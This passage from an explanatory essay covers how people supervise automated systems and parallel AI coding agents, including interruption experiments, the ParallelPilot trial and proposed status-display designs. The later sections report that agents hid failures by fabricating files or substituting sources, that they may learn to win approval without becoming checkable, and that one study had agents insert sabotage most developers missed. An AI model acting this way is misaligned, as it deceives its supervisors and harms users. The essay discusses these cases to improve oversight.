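Even a comparison with ordinary flights would not prove that interruptions cause accidents, because busy flights may have more interruptions and more of other problems. This is one reason experiments remain useful even when the accident record is long.

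Voluntary reports include more everyday events than accident files do, but they depend on the reporter noticing the error. The reporter may also explain the error wrongly, writing "I forgot" about a step they never knew was necessary, or blaming a distraction that had little to do with it. The number of reports can also rise without any increase in mistakes, because pilots have become more willing to send them.

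Of these cases, Los Angeles gives the strongest evidence of a memory failure, because the controller had given the first instruction herself barely a minute before the second. To judge how much the interruptions contributed, it would still be best to compare that evening with recordings of other evenings in the same tower when a controller held a plane on the runway, dealt with similar delays and remembered to clear it for takeoff.

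## Trials of designs that keep the record for the supervisor

At Los Angeles, the silent plane on the runway gave the controller no reminder that it was still waiting. An external record (a display, log, checklist or physical marker that holds task information) can provide one. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods and colleagues proposed rules for designing such records. They based the rules on accidents and on field studies in places such as cockpits and operating rooms, not on experiments comparing designs.

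Woods and colleagues' simplest advice is to remove modes that users don't need. Every mode is one more thing to learn and track, which designers often overlook because modes are so easy to add to a computer. Andre and Degani's comparison of look-alike states is one way to find the modes most likely to mislead people. Woods and colleagues also tell designers to assume that some mistakes will still happen, and to make them easy to notice and correct before they do harm.

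Before heart surgery, physicians had to set up an automated drug-infusion controller in eleven steps. They often left out the ninth, closing the wheel on a clip, which had no visible connection with the others. The finished assembly did not show the omission, so they could check for it only by taking the assembly apart. A checklist would help physicians remember the step, and an indicator would help them discover that they had missed it. If the device would not start with the clip open, they would not need to remember the step.

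The advice for data displays is to put each value in context, highlight changes and show how the data differ from what should be happening. Turning a number red shows that something is abnormal but not what normal would be.

When an oxygen tank exploded during the Apollo 13 mission, one flight controller's screen showed the change in the tank's pressure. The reading was 996 pounds per square inch, which was high but acceptable, then 1,008 one second later and 19 three seconds after that. The controller missed the change because the reading was one of 54 changing numbers on the screen. He soon saw that the tank had lost its pressure, but by then many other readings were abnormal too, and the team took 54 minutes to work out what had happened.

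Woods and colleagues graphed the pressure, which made its peak and collapse obvious. Their criticism of the screen is fair, but they already knew which of the 54 numbers to plot. The change might have been almost as hard to see on a screen with 54 graphs. Designers of real displays have to decide in advance which changes matter, and they are most likely to leave out the failures that nobody foresaw.

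Designers can also find out what an existing display lacks by looking for paper notes stuck on or near the computer. Woods and colleagues suggest this because the notes show what the system forces people to remember. If the developer with three AI agents has a note reading "backup!" on the edge of the screen, the display should probably show whether the backup is on.

### When a machine should interrupt

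A display can't help someone who isn't looking at it, so designers must also decide when a machine should interrupt. Interruptions can disrupt work. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design*, describe a simulator experiment in which airline pilots' procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when air traffic control interrupted them.

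McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways of timing interruptions. Thirty-six people, mostly students, played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, in different places, to reach safety. In each trial of four and a half minutes, the players also had to do 80 small matching tasks, choosing a shape by its colour or outline. A matching task hid the game completely while the diplomats kept falling, much as a supervised machine keeps working while its supervisor attends to another.

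| Method | When the matching task appeared | Best for | Worst for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it arose | Doing the matches promptly, completing them | Matching accuracy, pressing the right keys |
| Negotiated | When the player chose, after a brief flash | Saving diplomats | Doing the matches promptly, completing them |
| Mediated | When few diplomats were on screen, or too many matches were waiting | Completing the matches | No measure of performance |
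| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Switching tasks as little as possible | Saving diplomats, doing the matches promptly, completing them |

Some of these entries are ties, such as immediate and mediated interruptions, which did about equally well for completing the matches. McFarlane recommended letting people negotiate interruptions unless small delays are critical, in which case the machine should interrupt immediately.

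McFarlane's version of the negotiated method signalled a waiting match only with a 0.15-second flash, so players had to remember the waiting matches while concentrating on the game, which is a prospective memory task. This may partly explain why the method did badly on promptness. A small counter that stayed on the screen might have kept most of the benefit of choice with less delay, but the experiment did not include one.

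Seventeen players liked the negotiated method best, and five liked it least. McFarlane noticed that some players seemed to follow the hidden game in their heads and fitted single matches into gaps in the game. Others let the matches pile up, did them all at once and were briefly lost when the game reappeared. McFarlane did not measure these differences, but the impressions suggest that choosing when to handle an interruption is more useful to people who can keep track of the hidden task.

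The matching tasks were unrelated to the game, whereas a message from a machine often contains news about the work it interrupts. The delays also lasted only seconds, so the results are better evidence about dividing attention than about remembering a job for an hour.

Mediation was never the worst method, but McFarlane's computer only had to count the diplomats on the screen to judge how busy a person was. A supervisor's workload is harder to judge, and McFarlane notes that someone then has to supervise the mediator. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose a mediator for cybersecurity alerts on submarines. It would estimate the operator's workload from signs such as nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres, and hold back low-value alerts at busy times. It would also keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly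 make the operator review a sample. Conklin, Gao and North have not yet tested whether such signs predict how well an operator reviews alerts.

### Displays for catching up

A person who returns after an interruption needs to remember what they were doing and find out what has changed. Scott and colleagues focused on the second need in a study that called nine students away from four simulated drones. An earlier study by St. John and colleagues had found that a written list of events helped people more than a video replay, which took a long time to watch. Scott and colleagues tried to combine the two in a timeline with a symbol for each event. In one version, clicking a symbol showed the map at that moment. Another version could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed. A third group had neither version, but everyone had a written message history.

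The timeline made no statistically reliable difference to how quickly people recovered. People who had it reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without it, but the researchers described this only as a trend. The one improvement they called significant was in the accuracy of simple decisions, but its p-value of 0.102 just missed their lenient threshold of 0.1. There was no sign of a benefit for complex decisions. With about three people per version, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so it does not show that the timeline was useless.

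The students' behaviour may be more informative than the averages. They relied on the symbols for threats and targets, which affected their decisions, and mostly ignored the symbols for routine changes in the drones. Several found the timeline cluttered. Because it showed the past on a separate screen, they also had to work out how each event related to the present situation. The developer would have the same problem after returning from a phone call to a complete log of three agents' actions, most of which needed no response.

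A later study by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings had a more favourable result. People acting as the commander of a simulated drone team recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately when they had an interactive timeline.

These timelines record what the machines did. To remind a person of a missed step, a computer also needs information about what the person is trying to do. Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer built the Georgia Tech Crew Activity Tracking System (GT-CATS) to infer this for pilots of the Boeing 757 and 767. It contained a model of the pilots' work, broken down from phases of flight to individual actions. It used the state of the aircraft and the current clearance to predict what the pilot should do next, then compared each action with its predictions. If an action didn't match, the system checked whether the pilot was doing the job in another acceptable way before treating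 the action as a possible error.

GT-CATS's designers tested it with airline pilots and judged it effective at predicting and interpreting their actions as they happened. This result shows that a computer can follow a pilot's work, but not that its reminders would prevent omissions. Pilots also follow published procedures, whereas a computer would have no procedure from which to infer that a software developer means to turn the nightly backup on again, unless the developer had recorded that intention somewhere.

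### A planner, a log and a status display

The most direct test with AI agents comes from *ParallelPilot*. The researchers first interviewed 14 regular users of parallel agents in their own organisation, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. One said they "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" in another window. Half kept written logs of decisions and results, and ten arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. Even so, they most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed a quick response.

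The researchers identified five practices from the interviews: planning the work, isolating jobs that might conflict, logging what happened, observing progress, and deciding which job needs attention first. They then built a tool to support these practices. Its planner uses an AI model to find jobs that depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes an order. A logger saves each session in full and writes a medium-length account and a short summary. A status display sorts the jobs into done, running and next. A job's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The developer still answers in the agent's window.

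Sixteen developers each worked on one project with the tool and on another with only GitHub Copilot, in an order that the researchers varied. They had 20 minutes per project to complete six tickets, which are written requests for software changes. In both conditions they could run several agents and keep their own notes.

| Measure (average) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
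| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents* | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Need for manual bookkeeping* | 4.63 | 2.50 |
| Noticing that an agent had finished or needed help* | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress* | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on* | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control of the agents* | 3.94 | 4.31 |

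*Participants' own ratings, from 1 to 7.

Every difference except the last two was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 63% gain in tickets per minute is large. The limit of six tickets may have hidden part of the gain, since fourteen people finished all six with the tool and eight did without it.

The second-to-last row is the most relevant to keeping track of tasks. People felt much better informed about overall progress, but the improvement in knowing what each agent was doing was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. One participant described focusing less on each agent and more on the whole. A supervisor can know that two jobs are running and one is waiting without remembering the instructions for any of them.

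The researchers did not test participants' memory of the jobs, so the evidence about tracking consists of ratings by people who knew which tool was new. It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. In an exploratory analysis, people who reported a larger improvement in coordination tended to complete more work, while those who reported better monitoring tended to feel more efficient, so the planner may have contributed more to the extra tickets than the status display. Participants also watched a five-minute introduction to the five practices before using the tool. Nearly all had limited experience of parallel work, and experienced users with their own methods might gain less.

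The tasks also left out much of a supervisor's work. Participants had only 20 minutes, so they never had to remember a postponed action overnight, and they did not have to review or merge the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change, not that the change was right. At the measured rates, a ticket took 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 with it. If a careful review added five minutes to each, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain in speed would fall from 63% to about 20%.

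Participants did not feel significantly more in control with the tool, or more successful when they stepped in to redirect an agent. With 16 people, this does not rule out a modest improvement. Interviews afterwards suggest why any improvement may have been small. A tool that does the bookkeeping may also take away some of what people learn by doing it themselves. Two participants said that switching between windows normally refreshed their memory, because they had to reconstruct what each agent had done. Another described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". This agrees with the comparison by Qiao and colleagues, in which the developers who watched the agent most understood the code best.

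### Whether the burden belongs with the user

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that makers of agents leave nearly all of this burden to users. Agents are too flexible for anyone to test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to watch them work. The makers tell users to check results and approve actions, but users are also trying to get their own work done. Users get more text than they can read, and so many approval requests that they stop paying attention to the requests. Relying on the agent then weakens the skills they need to judge it. If companies also train agents on users' approvals, agents may get better at winning approval without becoming easier to check.

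Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies of six kinds:

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The person records their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then presents all its changes together |
| Monitoring of oversight | The employer plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them |
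| Training | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | The reviewer is not someone who benefits from approving the work |

Their paper presents an argument and does not test these remedies. Some of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and two of the monitoring methods are new. The *ParallelPilot* trial tested a display that directs attention, which belongs with the better-chosen decisions, but it did not measure whether people caught more mistakes. Neither that trial nor the experiments by McFarlane and by Scott and colleagues tested planted errors, rotation or separate reviewers.

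Deliberate checks also take the supervisor's time. If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, three extra minutes of checks would lower the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, from 5 to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5. An employer who wants each developer to run more agents therefore has a reason to leave the checks out. Mitchell and colleagues also mention early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

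They answer three alternative views, including the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but their evidence of lasting harm is limited. It includes users' own reports and recordings of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, and neither measures how well someone supervises agents after months of practice.

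Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but disagree with those who expect them to solve the problem. They say that people seldom read explanations closely and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. *ParallelPilot* partly supports both views, since a better interface made tracking easier but did not clearly improve control.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute some people's expectation that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. They add that training on users' preferences could make matters worse if users prefer fluent, confident answers. Even a perfectly aligned agent could not keep track of the paused backup if nobody had told it about the pause.

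### When the summary is wrong

Most of these tools save time by giving the supervisor a summary to read instead of the full record. A summary written by an AI model can contain a false statement or leave out a failure, and the omission is harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for example by substituting another source for an unavailable one or fabricating a file.

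A fairly reliable summary may be the hardest kind to supervise. Suppose agents fail at 10 jobs in 100, and their summaries reveal nine of the failures. The developer then reads 91 favourable summaries, 90 of them true. Checking them would almost always seem like a waste of time, but a developer who stopped checking would miss one failure in every 100 jobs, or about one a week at 20 jobs a day.

A second AI model that summarises the first agent's account does not solve this, because it may repeat errors in that account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing summaries with the raw log of actions and occasionally giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't. Such tests may reveal an agent that invents results, but an agent that passes them could still omit a failure in ordinary work.

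*ParallelPilot* cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitoring system warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code. A warning the developer can dismiss with one click may therefore protect less than a rule that stops the work until someone has looked at the evidence.

### A design for the three jobs

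These results can guide a design for the developer's three agents. Each job keeps a fixed place on the screen, with its goal and last command at the top. Underneath, the display compares what has happened with what should have happened by now. Nobody has tested this combination of features.

| | Library upgrade | Search repair | Data copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reports | Pages changed, tests passed and failed, and whether the draft is late | Its question, when it asked, and what depends on the answer | Batches finished and batches expected, both record counts, and whether the backup is on |
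| When it interrupts | When it stops on an error, or if there is no draft by 11:00 | With a labelled notice that stays until the developer answers | When the 10:40 comparison is ready, and at once if it cannot pause safely |
| When it stops by itself | Before changing refunds or releasing anything | While it waits for an answer, and before deleting any account | At the end of a batch for the comparison, and if the counts disagree |
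| How to check the source | Open the changed files and the test results | Search for both spellings of the name | Run the count on each database, and open the backup system's own status page |

If the upgrade hits an error at 10:34, its entry changes from "running" to "stopped at 10:34, draft due 11:00", so the developer no longer has to notice that a draft is missing. A notice stays at the edge of the screen until the developer opens it. This is McFarlane's negotiated method with a lasting notice instead of a flash.

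Most jobs can wait for the developer because they stop before doing anything harmful. If the record counts disagree, for example, the copy has already paused, so a ten-minute delay does no damage. The developer needs to be interrupted immediately only when a job can't stop safely. This keeps urgent alarms rare, which should help the developer take them seriously.

The developer no longer has to remember their place in a sequence to do the 10:40 check. The computer pauses the copy, runs both counts and shows them side by side with the time of each. The figures are still there after an interruption such as a phone call. They come directly from the databases rather than from the agent's account of them, and the developer can rerun the same count with one click.

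Each reply also stays attached to its question. The developer answers the search agent in a box that repeats the question about José and Jose. If the agent has since asked something else, the system rejects the old answer, so a "yes" about spelling cannot be taken as permission to delete accounts. This would not help with the colleague's message, "Yes, treat them as the same", because the display can't show which question the colleague meant. The developer could avoid this by forwarding each question with its job's name and asking the colleague to reply to it directly.

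The paused backup needs the strongest protection, because forgetting to restart it has no visible effect until someone needs the backup. When the developer pauses it, the system adds "turn backup on" to the data copy's entry. Even if the agent reports success, the entry turns green only when the backup system confirms that backups are on again. Similarly, the system will not release the upgrade until the developer confirms having sent the warning to the finance team. This protection is weaker, because a person can tick a box out of habit, the way the first officer at Dallas-Fort Worth answered the flaps item.

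If the display loses contact with an agent, the last status may stay on the screen and look current, so each entry shows when the system last received data and changes to "unknown" after two minutes without any. The developer also opens the source for a few randomly chosen jobs each week, including some with favourable summaries, because checking only jobs with reported problems would miss any failure hidden by a favourable summary.

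Stopping the copy is not always safe, however. If the counts disagree at 10:40 and the developer has gone home ill, the copy will wait all day with the backup off. The design therefore also needs a deadline for the backup. If nobody has responded by 6 p.m., the system alerts a named colleague, who can read in the entry why the copy stopped and decide whether to turn the backup on before night.
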